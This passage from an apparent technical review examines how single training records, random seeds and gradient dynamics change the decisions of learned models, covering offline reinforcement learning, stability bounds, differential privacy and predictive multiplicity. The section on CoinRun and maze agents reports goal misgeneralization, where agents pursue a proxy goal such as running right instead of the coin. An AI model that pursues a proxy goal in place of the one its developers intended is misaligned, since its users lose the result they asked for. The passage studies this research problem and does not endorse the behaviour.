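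Removing one of N similar transitions changes this average by (average − target of the removed transition)/(N − 1). If five transitions average 10 and the removed one has a target of 2, the average rises by 2. With 100 similar transitions, it would rise by only 0.08. The change then alters the targets of transitions that lead to this situation, and of the transitions that lead to those. Gottesman and colleagues describe this as a ripple effect. Transitions therefore have the most influence when they are in sparse regions of the data and lead to unusual returns.

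Gottesman and colleagues applied the method to intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure, using 346 patient histories with 6,863 transitions. Only six transitions changed the estimated value by more than 5%, but one of them changed it by 29%. That transition recorded a sharp fall in blood pressure that nobody had treated. An intensive-care doctor looked at the surrounding records and concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. When the researchers replaced it with the patient's last normal reading, the transition no longer had a large influence. The doctor attributed another of the six to a wrong time stamp.

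This calculation is exact and involves no random seed, so noise from retraining can't explain the 29%. It shows that bootstrapping can give one record a large effect even without a neural network or the maximum. But the effect is on the estimated value of a fixed policy, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained without the record would recommend different treatments.

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, measured how an offline agent's actions changed when it was retrained without part of the log. They sorted the log's trajectories (each the sequence of transitions from one episode) into clusters and left out one cluster at a time. In a small grid world, an average of 8.2% of the agent's actions changed. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, repeated the experiment and found 7.1%,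 though their figures for the Atari game Seaquest didn't match the original. A cluster is a much larger part of the log than one patient would be. To attribute the changed actions to the missing trajectories, one would also need to know how much actions differ between agents trained on the full log with different random seeds.

A hospital might have to retrain an agent in this way if patients asked it to erase their data. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a faster substitute, which adjusts the existing agent to remove the influence of chosen trajectories. On three simulated control tasks, the average returns of the adjusted agents differed from those of retrained agents by 2.2%, 0.9% and 1.6%. Neither kind of agent is supposed to retain anything from the deleted trajectories, so these differences don't measure the effect of deleting them.

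*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traced individual decisions back to single records. Its agent drives a car in a simulator and keeps its Q-values in a table, with one entry for each combination of situation and action. The agent gathered its data as it drove, with some help from a rule-based teacher. Irfan and colleagues logged every update, then replayed the updates from the same starting table, leaving some out. Like Rege's replay, this keeps the later data unchanged.

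On the hardest task, the log contained 344,627 updates, of which 75,614 recorded a hazard such as a collision or leaving the road. The original agent reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. The agent reached it from none of them when the hazardous updates were removed, or when they were kept without their penalties. These updates made up 22% of the log, so neither change was small, and no test removed an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison. In three of the six training stages, the same treatment changed the result for at most two of the 40 starting positions.

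Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions that an altered agent made shortly before failing and that the original agent would have made differently. In 46 cases, they could make the original agent choose the failing action by removing a small group of hazardous updates or their penalties. The median group contained one update. In one case, the original agent preferred braking and steering left to accelerating straight ahead by a margin of 6.14. Removing a single update, from an episode in which going straight had taken the car off the road, made the agent prefer going straight by 1.49.

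These 46 cases are weak evidence of how fragile a typical decision is, because Irfan and colleagues searched for the smallest group that would change each decision. Many of the agent's choices on the hardest task were also near ties. When they removed the same number of hazardous updates at random from elsewhere in the log, the decision never changed. This is expected with a table, where most updates concern other entries. In a neural network, every record adjusts weights that many decisions share, so removing an unrelated record could also have an effect.

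### Learning passively from another agent's data

None of this separates the contribution of bootstrapping from that of the data or the network. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tried to separate them using pairs of agents on Atari games. An active agent played and learned in the usual way. A passive agent learned from the same batches in the same order but did not influence the active agent's actions, so it was in effect learning from a fixed log. Both agents used the same deep version of Q-learning, and their networks differed only in their starting weights.

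The passive agents generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average across 57 games. This is close to a seed baseline because both agents trained on identical data, but that data came from the active agent's own play and so helped to correct its mistakes in particular. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, since many actions in games such as Pong have no lasting consequences.

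Ostrovski and colleagues then replaced the passive agent's bootstrapped targets with the active agent's, so that both networks trained on the same targets. The passive agent stopped overestimating values relative to the active one, but it still failed to learn properly in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it.

In another series of experiments, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained active agent. The active agent then stopped learning but kept playing, so the copy trained on data from the same policy it had started with. Even so, the copy's performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

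The collapse also occurred when the copy learned by ordinary supervised regression to predict the return that followed each logged action. This method uses no bootstrapping and no maximum in the target. The copy predicted the returns of the usual actions well, but it overestimated some actions that the original had rarely taken, and then chose them because they had the highest estimates. Choosing the action with the highest estimate can therefore harm performance even when training involves no maximum.

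The passive agents did better when their training data covered the rare actions better, either because the active agent explored more or because 10% to 20% of the data came from the passive agents' own play. The gap between passive and active agents disappeared when half of the data came from the passive agents' own play. It also became much smaller, and in some games closed, when the passive network learned to copy the active network's estimates for every action in a situation, instead of learning only about the action taken.

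These experiments removed no records, and they are mainly about poor performance, which doesn't imply brittleness because an agent could fail in the same way every time. The experiments also used plain Q-learning, without the restrictions that BCQ and similar methods place on rare actions. Still, they show that an agent can do badly on data it cannot influence, even with supervised training.

A loan model may have a milder form of this problem, because its scores for types of applicant that the bank rarely accepted are also extrapolations. But a wrong decision about one applicant doesn't determine who applies next, whereas a game-playing agent's mistake can lead to a situation that its data barely cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

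### Imitation learning on the same log

Imitation learning is ordinary supervised learning in which a network is trained to predict the action that the person in the log took. A direct test would be to train an offline reinforcement learning agent and an imitation agent on the same log, then delete the same few patients and retrain both with many seeds. Comparing each agent's flip rate with its own seed baseline would show which was more sensitive to the deletion.

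None of these studies makes that comparison. Sun and Tang trained models to imitate clinicians, but used them in their agents and in the scoring. The regression experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues removes bootstrapping, but its agent still chooses actions by their estimated value, which an imitation agent doesn't do.

In the hospital example, an imitation agent would be more stable than a Q-learning agent. The doctors gave the high dose to one patient in 1,000, so a model that recommends their most common choice would recommend the standard dose with or without that patient's record. But if the doctors had given each dose to about half of the patients, one record could change the imitation agent's recommendation. A Q-learning agent would still recommend the standard dose, because it would have hundreds of rewards for each dose, averaging 10 for the standard dose and 5 for the high dose.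 Which method is more sensitive may therefore depend on whether the log contains more rare actions with misleading outcomes or more situations in which the doctors were evenly divided.

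## How gradient training spreads a small change in any deep network

Loan models, imitation agents and deep reinforcement learning agents normally learn by gradient updates. These updates can make a tiny initial difference between two training runs grow, even if every later batch of data is identical.

### How a small difference grows

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. In each update, the training program multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights. For a batch of 100 loans, it uses the average of the 100 individual gradients. If the bank deletes one of those loans and the program averages the other 99, the update changes by

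η × (gradient of the deleted loan − average gradient of the other 99) / 100

If η = 0.1 and the two gradients differ by 1, a weight ends up 0.001 away from where it would have been.

In the next step both runs use the same batch, but they measure the slope at slightly different weights. How much the slopes differ depends on the curvature h, the rate at which the slope changes as the weight changes. For a single weight, the difference Δ between the runs changes like this:

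Δ(after the update) ≈ (1 − ηh) · Δ(before the update)

Suppose η = 0.1. In a gentle valley with h = 2, the factor is 0.8, so the difference shrinks toward zero. On a ridge, where the curvature is negative, h = −1 gives a factor of 1.1, so the difference grows. In a very narrow valley with h = 25, each update overshoots the bottom and the factor is −1.5, so the difference grows and switches sign with each update.

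For a network with many weights, a matrix H of curvatures (the Hessian) replaces h, and the factor becomes I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. The difference can then shrink in some directions and grow in others. Liu and colleagues separated this optimisation effect from the effect of collecting new data.

For example, the loss (w² − 1)²/4 has minima at w = −1 and w = 1 and a local maximum at 0. Suppose w is 0.0005 in the run with the loan and −0.0005 in the run without it. With η = 0.1, the difference grows by about 10% per step at first, and after 100 steps w is 0.99 in one run and −0.99 in the other. The loss is close to zero in both, so comparing losses would not show that the runs have separated. If w had been 0.500 and 0.501 instead, both runs would have ended at 1 despite the deletion.

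### Changing one weight by one bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, looked for the smallest change that makes two training runs diverge. They trained a 14-layer network on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, then trained it again with the same data order, other random choices and starting weights, except for one weight, which they changed by the smallest amount the computer can store. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

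The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. The gap then narrowed, and the networks finished at 90.0% and 90.12%.

Their predictions for individual images are a different matter. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks with one-bit changes and compared them in pairs. They did the same for networks that differed in their random seeds, and for several other types of model:

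| Model and data | Disagreement after a one-bit change | Disagreement when all random factors vary |
|---|---|---|
| 14-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 18-layer network, ImageNet photographs | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Small network, MNIST digits | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| One fully connected hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |

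For the 14-layer network, a one-bit change therefore altered about 1,060 of the 10,000 test predictions, nearly as many as changing the starting weights, data order and random image alterations all together. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was only 0.21 percentage points.

The linear model has no hidden layers, and its loss surface has no ridges. The effect of the one-bit change stayed vanishingly small in this model, though other random factors still made linear models disagree on 5.5% of images. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to create the instability.

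Disagreement also varied with the width of the network. When Summers and Dinneen made the layers of the 14-layer network eight times as wide, a one-bit change altered 3.8% of predictions. When they made the layers an eighth as wide, it altered 38%. The wide networks were also more accurate, so it's unclear whether width itself reduces disagreement.

### When training is most sensitive

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when a change has to occur to alter the course of training. They trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly altered the copy's weights. They then trained both on the same batches in the same order. Without the alteration, the two networks stayed identical.

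They used two kinds of alteration. One moved the weights in the direction of an extra training step on a randomly chosen batch, and the other moved them in random directions. They measured the size of each alteration relative to the scale of the network's starting weights. At the end of training they compared the networks in four ways:

- The distance between the two sets of weights.
- The loss barrier. They mixed the two networks' weights in different proportions and measured how far the loss rose above a straight line between the two networks' own losses. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks are in the same valley of the loss surface.
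- The loss barrier after reordering. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's function unchanged, so they reordered the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible before mixing.
- The similarity of the networks' internal signals. They compared the outputs of the last main block of layers on 1,000 inputs, using a measure called angular CKA.

The main experiments used a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. At the very start of training, an alteration of 0.01%, or of a single weight, reliably produced large barriers. The same alterations had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only alterations of about 10% produced any barrier.

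Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions rather than the same function with its neurons in a different order. A better matching method might still find an order that lowers them.

The differences did not grow exponentially, as they would have if the stretching factor had stayed constant. Alterations of different sizes also produced nearly indistinguishable growth curves. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that exponential growth should not be required for sensitivity to initial conditions. The usual measure, the Lyapunov exponent, describes the average growth of infinitely small differences over infinite time, but a training run starts with a finite difference and stops after a finite number of steps.

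Kwok and colleagues made training more stable, with lower barriers, by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and by using a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two changes helped further but did not remove the instability at the start of training. Their results on batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) are hard to use because the conclusions about both in the main text are the opposite of those in the appendix.

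The early phase seems much longer in the results of Summers and Dinneen. When they trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let the random factors vary, final accuracy varied almost as much as when the factors varied from the start. But their random factors kept varying until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made only one alteration. The measures also differ, and two networks in the same valley can still disagree about individual images.

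### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Many practical models are made by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a larger or more general dataset and training it further on a new task. A hospital with a few thousand scans might do this, so it matters whether fine-tuning avoids the unstable early phase.

In a test on small image tasks, Kwok and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Starting from late in the first stage of training, alterations of up to 1% produced barriers of 0.00. When the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the barriers were at most 0.01.

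The weights still moved apart. When Kwok and colleagues altered the network at the start of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, increasing the alteration from 0.001% to 1% raised the final distance between the networks only from 39.4 to 40.4. They also note that networks with no barrier between them still differed in their internal signals, probably because such networks can perform differently on individual examples. A low barrier therefore doesn't show that a hospital's fine-tuned models would give each patient the same result.

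More pretraining does not always lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, on mathematical problems. Among four image models, one given an extra round of training before fine-tuning had barriers about ten times as high as its counterpart without it. They suspect that long pretraining can fit a network so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this explanation directly. Each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs.

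### A deleted example as a new random seed

Neither study deleted a training example, but the one-bit change was enough to make networks disagree as much as if they had different seeds. Deleting the loan in the earlier example changed a weight by 0.001, about two million times as much as the one-bit change. Deleting an example early in training is therefore unlikely to have a much smaller effect.

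The timing makes this less certain. With the batches of 128 images that Kwok and colleagues used, the first 0.5% of training covers 16,000 of the 50,000 images, so a randomly deleted image would have had only a 32% chance of appearing in that most sensitive phase. But their standard run makes 64 passes through the data, so the deletion changes 64 updates, not just one.

Deleting a loan may also change the order of all the others. Many programs shuffle the data using the seed and the number of examples, so removing one loan from 50,000 can completely reorder the rest, even with the same seed. Every batch then changes, as it would with a new seed for the data order. For the 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, Summers and Dinneen found that changing only the data order produced 10.6% disagreement.

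If training amplifies the difference until it no longer depends on the size of the initial change, we can learn little about the deleted record from the number of flipped decisions. That would explain how deleting one loan with a fixed seed could flip 600 decisions in the bank's earlier comparison, even though nearly all of those flips cancel out when averaged over seeds.

The record may still have a systematic influence, because it pushes the weights in a similar direction whenever it comes up, and this push can survive averaging while the scattered flips cancel out. Someone who designs a change for a particular effect can exploit this. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Koh and Liang (2017) in which an imperceptible change to one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test images. They take it as evidence that the two training processes followed different paths. But a well-aimed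 change could flip those predictions even if training didn't amplify small differences, so the result doesn't show what a typical change would do.

Averaging the predictions of several networks makes the result less dependent on the random seed. In experiments by Summers and Dinneen, single networks disagreed on 10.7% of images, averages of ten networks on 2.9%, and averages of 20 networks on 2.0%. Averaging five snapshots from a single training run reduced the disagreement to 6.1% and took no more training than one ordinary network. Averaging should also reduce the scattered changes in predictions after a training record is deleted, but not the record's systematic influence.

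### Uniform stability

Mathematicians have proved limits on how much one example can matter. A training procedure is uniformly stable with limit u if replacing any one example in any dataset changes the average loss on any test case by at most u, where the average is over the procedure's random choices. Unlike the leave-one-out stability described earlier, uniform stability must hold for every possible dataset and test case.

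Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved such a limit for stochastic gradient descent with convex losses. A convex loss surface is shaped like a bowl, possibly with flat parts, so it has no ridges. Logistic regression, a linear model that banks have long used for credit scoring, has a convex loss. The proof also requires that the loss changes by at most L when the weights move by one unit, that the curvature never exceeds a limit β, and that no step size is larger than 2/β. Under these conditions,

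u ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of all the step sizes)

where n is the number of training examples.

To see why, suppose the program trains on one randomly chosen example at a time. In most steps, both runs use the same example. The curvature lies between 0 and β, so the factor 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1 and the distance between the runs can't grow. With probability 1/n, the program picks the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL. The expected growth per step is therefore at most 2ηL/n. Summing this over all steps bounds the expected distance between the weights, and multiplying that bound by L bounds the expected difference in loss.

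Suppose the bank trains a model with a convex loss on 50,000 loans, going through them ten times with a step size of 0.001 and L = 1. The 500,000 step sizes add up to 500, so the limit is 2 × 500 / 50,000 = 0.02. Replacing any one loan therefore changes the expected loss for any applicant by at most 0.02.

If the curvature is also at least some positive number γ in every direction, the limit becomes 2L²/(γn), which is 0.004 when γ = 0.01. This limit holds however long training lasts, because the runs move back together between the steps in which the differing example drives them apart.

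### What weakens for deep networks

The loss surface of a deep network has ridges, so a step on a shared example can multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηβ. Hardt and colleagues still prove a limit for non-convex losses between 0 and 1, but only if the step sizes never increase and the size of step number t is at most c/t for some constant c. After T steps, the limit is

u ≤ (1 + 1/(βc)) / (n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(βc + 1)) × T^(βc/(βc + 1))

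The proof relies on the two runs being identical until the program first picks the example that differs. That usually happens some way into the first pass, when the step sizes are already small, so later updates can't enlarge the difference as much.

With 50,000 loans, 500,000 steps and β, c and L all equal to 1, the limit is 0.04. If β is 10, the limit is about 3.6, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

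The theorem also requires step sizes unlike those in ordinary training. With c = 1, the largest step size allowed at step 500 is 0.002. In the standard setting of Kwok and colleagues, the learning rate rises during the first 500 steps and reaches 0.1. A larger c would allow that peak but weaken the limit, and the theorem would still not cover a rising learning rate.

Some methods that tighten these limits have little effect on how often real networks disagree. Hardt and colleagues show that the limit is tighter with shorter training or with clipping, which caps the size of each gradient. Summers and Dinneen found that clipping made no difference to the variation between networks. When they trained for between 50 and 2,000 passes, the disagreement stayed between 10.6% and 11.4%. These results are consistent with the theorems, which set an upper limit on changes in expected loss and don't predict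 how many decisions will flip.

### Stable expected loss with many flipped decisions

Suppose the loss is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss for an applicant is then the share of seeds that lead to a wrong decision, so uniform stability with limit u means that changing one record can't alter anyone's chance of approval by more than u. In other words, it limits systematic influence. (The theorems by Hardt and colleagues don't apply directly to this loss, because it jumps from 0 to 1.)

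But uniform stability doesn't limit the flip rate. Suppose a program ignores the content of the loan records and decides each application by a simulated coin toss, generated from the seed and a checksum of the data file. Replacing one record changes the checksum and flips about half of all decisions, even with the same seed. Across seeds, everyone's chance of approval is still 50%, so the program is uniformly stable with a limit of 0.

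The proof for convex losses rules out this kind of behaviour, because it compares two runs that use the examples in the same order and limits the expected distance between their weights. Even so, decisions can flip near the cut-off. Suppose the loss is the distance between an applicant's score and the correct label, and its average change is at most 0.02, as in the bank example. An applicant's score could fall from 0.51 to 0.49, turning an approval into a refusal if the cut-off is 0.50. If 400 of 10,000 applicants have scores within 0.02 of the cut-off, all 400 decisions could flip without any score changing by more than 0.02. An applicant with a score of 0.70 is safer, because the chance that her score changes by 0.20 or more is at most 10%. If it were higher, the average change would exceed 0.02.

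### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides a limit that doesn't depend on the shape of the loss surface. A randomised training procedure is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible outcomes,

probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other + δ

The parameter δ is a small allowance for exceptions, set to zero in the following figures. At ε = 1, the multiplier is e, about 2.72. If an applicant has a 10% chance of refusal, changing one record in the training data can raise that chance to at most 27% or lower it to no less than 3.7%. If two records change, the multiplier becomes e², and the upper limit is 74%.

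The guarantee is weaker for borderline applicants. If someone's chance of refusal is 50%, changing one record could move it anywhere between 18% and 82%. With ε = 0.1, the range would be about 45% to 55%.

The usual method for training neural networks with differential privacy clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the batch total before updating the weights. Clipping limits how much one record can change the weights, and the noise hides that change. Later updates may amplify the change, but they also amplify the noise, so the privacy guarantee still holds for the finished network and every decision it makes.

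As with uniform stability, the guarantee concerns probabilities over random choices and doesn't limit how many decisions differ between two particular models. The coin-tossing program comes close to perfect privacy if its tosses are truly random, because the records have no effect on anyone's chances, but two runs of it still produce different decisions for about half of the applicants.

In *Arbitrary Decisions Are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) object that the added noise makes individual decisions more arbitrary. They studied three private training methods and found that predictions for the same person varied more between retrained models as the privacy protection became stronger. The extra variation differed across individuals and demographic groups. They recommend that developers measure it before using such a model to make decisions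 about people.

In an invented example, ordinary training refuses an applicant with 2% of random seeds, and private training refuses her with 20%. Two models trained with different seeds then disagree on her application 4% of the time under ordinary training and 32% of the time under private training. Private training makes her outcome depend less on any other person's record but more on the noise added during training.

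One reply is that ordinary deep networks already depend heavily on the seed, so only the extra variation from the noise counts against privacy. This is more convincing for a network whose seed baseline is 10% than for a linear model that barely varies. Another reply is that a random draw may be fairer than a decision that systematically depends on whether a stranger once applied to the same bank, although a refused applicant still won't find the reason in her own file.

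The bank could reduce the variation by averaging several private models, but each model uses the same records, so the privacy losses add up. By the simplest way of counting, ten models need an ε of 0.1 each to keep the total at 1, which means adding more noise to each. More training data would help without adding to the privacy loss, because hiding one record among 5 million takes less noise, relative to what the model learns from the rest, than hiding one among 50,000.

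## When the training data leave the learned rule undetermined

Gradient training can make two runs diverge, but the finished models will decide cases differently only if the data allow more than one good rule. In a small set of loan records, for example, everyone who repaid might have a high income and many years at the same address, while everyone who defaulted has neither. A rule based on income and a rule based on time at an address would both fit these records perfectly. The two rules would give different answers for a high earner who has just moved, and the records don't show which answer is right.

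The random seed or a single training record may determine which rule the model learns. For example, if the bank adds the record of a high earner who had just moved and defaulted on the loan, only the address rule still fits the data.

### The Rashomon set and ambiguity

Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026), in *Data as a Lever*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose loss on the training data is at most some threshold ε:

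Rashomon set = all weights θ for which L(θ, D) ≤ ε

Here L(θ, D) is the loss of a model with weights θ on the training data D. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it to machine learning in 2001. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) reports that he had noticed that small changes to the training set produced different decision trees with about the same error rate.

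Ambiguity, one measure of predictive multiplicity, is the share of test cases on which at least two models in the set disagree. Suppose the bank tests the three classifiers in its set on ten people. Classifier A is wrong about persons 1 and 2, B about persons 1 and 3, and C about persons 1 and 4. Each is 80% accurate. They disagree about persons 2, 3 and 4, so the ambiguity is 30%. Each pair disagrees about only two people, so its flip rate is 20%. Comparing the classifiers doesn't reveal the mistake about person 1, because all three make it.

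A fourth classifier that was wrong only about persons 5 and 6 would raise the ambiguity to 60%, because it would also disagree with the others about person 1. Adding models to the set never lowers the ambiguity, but it can raise or lower the average flip rate. Nobody can list the whole set for a deep network, so researchers calculate ambiguity from the models they have trained, and the true figure may be higher.

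### Two goals that earn the same reward

In reinforcement learning, the training data can leave an agent's goal undetermined. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In training, the agent starts on the left and the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. An agent that heads for the coin therefore collects the same reward as one that just runs to the right.

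Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a replication in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, so the agent may have collected most of its coins in passing.

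Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from 0% to 20%. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end of a test level. Moving it in more levels reduced this further.

When the coin was moved in 2% of the levels, an agent that always ran to the right would have lost very little reward. If it hit a moved coin by accident 55% of the time, it would miss the other 45%, or about 0.9% of all coins. Running right and heading for the coin would therefore earn almost the same average return, but any difference would favour heading for the coin.

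Two percent of 100,000 levels is still about 2,000, and the researchers changed them in exactly the way that separates the two goals. Moving an enemy in 2,000 levels might have had no effect on the agent's goal. But the changed levels don't have to cover every situation in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, describes another replication in which training with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of the level produced an agent that found coins anywhere.

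A modest change to the training data isn't always enough to change the rule an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to that corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

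Parts of a single agent can even learn different rules. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest value estimates when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall.

The agent consistently failed to pursue the coin across ten random seeds. So even when the training data leave the rule undetermined, the result doesn't have to depend on the seed, because the training method may strongly favour one rule. Running to the right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin.

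### Mazes in which a new seed changes the goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went for the gem 89% of the time, which suggested that they followed colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result with over 1,000 agents. They used a small maze without dead ends, which cut training time per agent from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes. They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes. A competent agent sometimes steps on one object on its way to the other, so they counted reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference.

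Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several showed no preference. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents in both groups remained competent, so retraining with a new seed could change which object an agent pursued without making it worse at finding its way.

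The explanation is that the agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. One that uses only the green grid can detect a green line but not a red one. In a second group of 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, about as many preferred a red line to a green one as preferred green to red. An agent's choice between these two lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Shape may account for some of the rest, since one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

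Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. They searched 22 measurements of each agent for unusual cases, so finding some isn't surprising. Still, if a behaviour occurs in one agent in 500, a test with ten seeds, like the one for CoinRun, would miss it about 98% of the time.

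As always with online agents, a new seed also meant new data, and here it even determined the training mazes.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) deliberately changed the training data. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a certain colour and shape. Twelve of the agents trained in one stage and 96 in two, with a goal for each stage. Brown and Young then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects and found their choices fairly consistent. They scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and in about 90% of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

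Shape generally mattered more than colour here, the opposite of the earlier result, so such agents don't follow colour as a general rule. Features of the first goal continued to attract agents after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's preferences substantially. Each stage lasted 3 million steps, so reversing them is a much larger change than removing a few records. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so some of the difference between agents with different histories may come from the seed.

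### Conflicting diagnoses from equally good models

Lockfisch and colleagues looked for the same problem in supervised models that classify medical images. They used five kinds of images (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays) and four types of deep network already trained on everyday photographs. For each of the 20 combinations, they replaced the network's last layer with random weights and trained the whole network on the medical images. They did this 50 times, changing only the last layer's starting weights. They trained another 500 networks to test the effect of network size, for a total of 1,500.

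They counted a model as equally good if the confidence interval for its error rate overlapped that of the best of the 50. By this standard, all but two of the 1,000 models in the main experiment were as good as the best of their group. Individual predictions varied much more in some groups than in others, as these two extremes show:

| Images and network | Training images | Average error | Two models disagree | At least two of 50 disagree |
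|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, ConvNeXt | 11,959 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Breast ultrasound, EfficientNetB2 | 546 | 11.5% | 10.6% | 50% |

The last column is the ambiguity of the 50 models. For breast ultrasound, it is almost five times the flip rate. Half the patients could have received a different result from some other model in the group, although two models picked at random would disagree on only one patient in nine or ten.

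The standard for "equally good" is lenient. The breast ultrasound test set has only 156 images, so a model with a 7.1% error rate counts as no better than one with a 17% error rate. Lockfisch and colleagues also used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same images and detects smaller differences. By that test, only 6 of the other 49 ConvNeXt models for abdominal CT scans were indistinguishable from the best one on the test set. Some of the conflicts are therefore between better and worse models, although a hospital with few test images may be unable to tell reliably which model is better.

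Agreement doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right. On chest X-rays, even the best EfficientNetB2 model had an error rate of 16.4%, yet two such models disagreed on only 2.7% of predictions. They mostly made the same mistakes, as the three classifiers did with person 1.

Higher accuracy generally came with less disagreement. On retinal scans, a larger version of EfficientNet raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On blood cells and abdominal CT scans, the larger network barely improved accuracy, and agreement hardly changed.

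Lockfisch and colleagues also formed groups of ten models that gave an answer only when all ten agreed. For abdominal CT scans with EfficientNetB2, two such groups disagreed on 2.4% of the images that both answered, compared with 4.1% for single models. But for breast ultrasounds, disagreement rose from 10.6% for single models to 13.0% for groups, so requiring unanimity doesn't always make predictions more stable.

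All the models in a group trained on the same images, so the results show how much predictions could conflict without any change in the data, not how many predictions would change if the hospital removed a patient's images from the training data.

### Labels that could have turned out differently

George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, changed the labels instead of the seed. A bank records a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying as either having repaid or not. If the same people could take out the same loans again, some labels would differ, and the bank would train a different model. George and colleagues call this observational multiplicity. The models trained on different draws of the labels count as one group because the same procedure produced them, even if their losses differ too much for one Rashomon set.

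A person's regret here is the variance of the model's predicted probability for that person over new draws of all the labels. It is estimated by training a model, using its predicted probabilities to draw new labels at random, training again on those labels, and repeating this many times.

For logistic regression, if a group of n people have identical features that nobody else shares, regret is about p(1 − p)/n, where p is their probability of repaying. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, regret is 0.00025, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. With only ten people, the standard deviation is 16 points. Regret is therefore highest for people with uncertain outcomes who resemble few others in the data.

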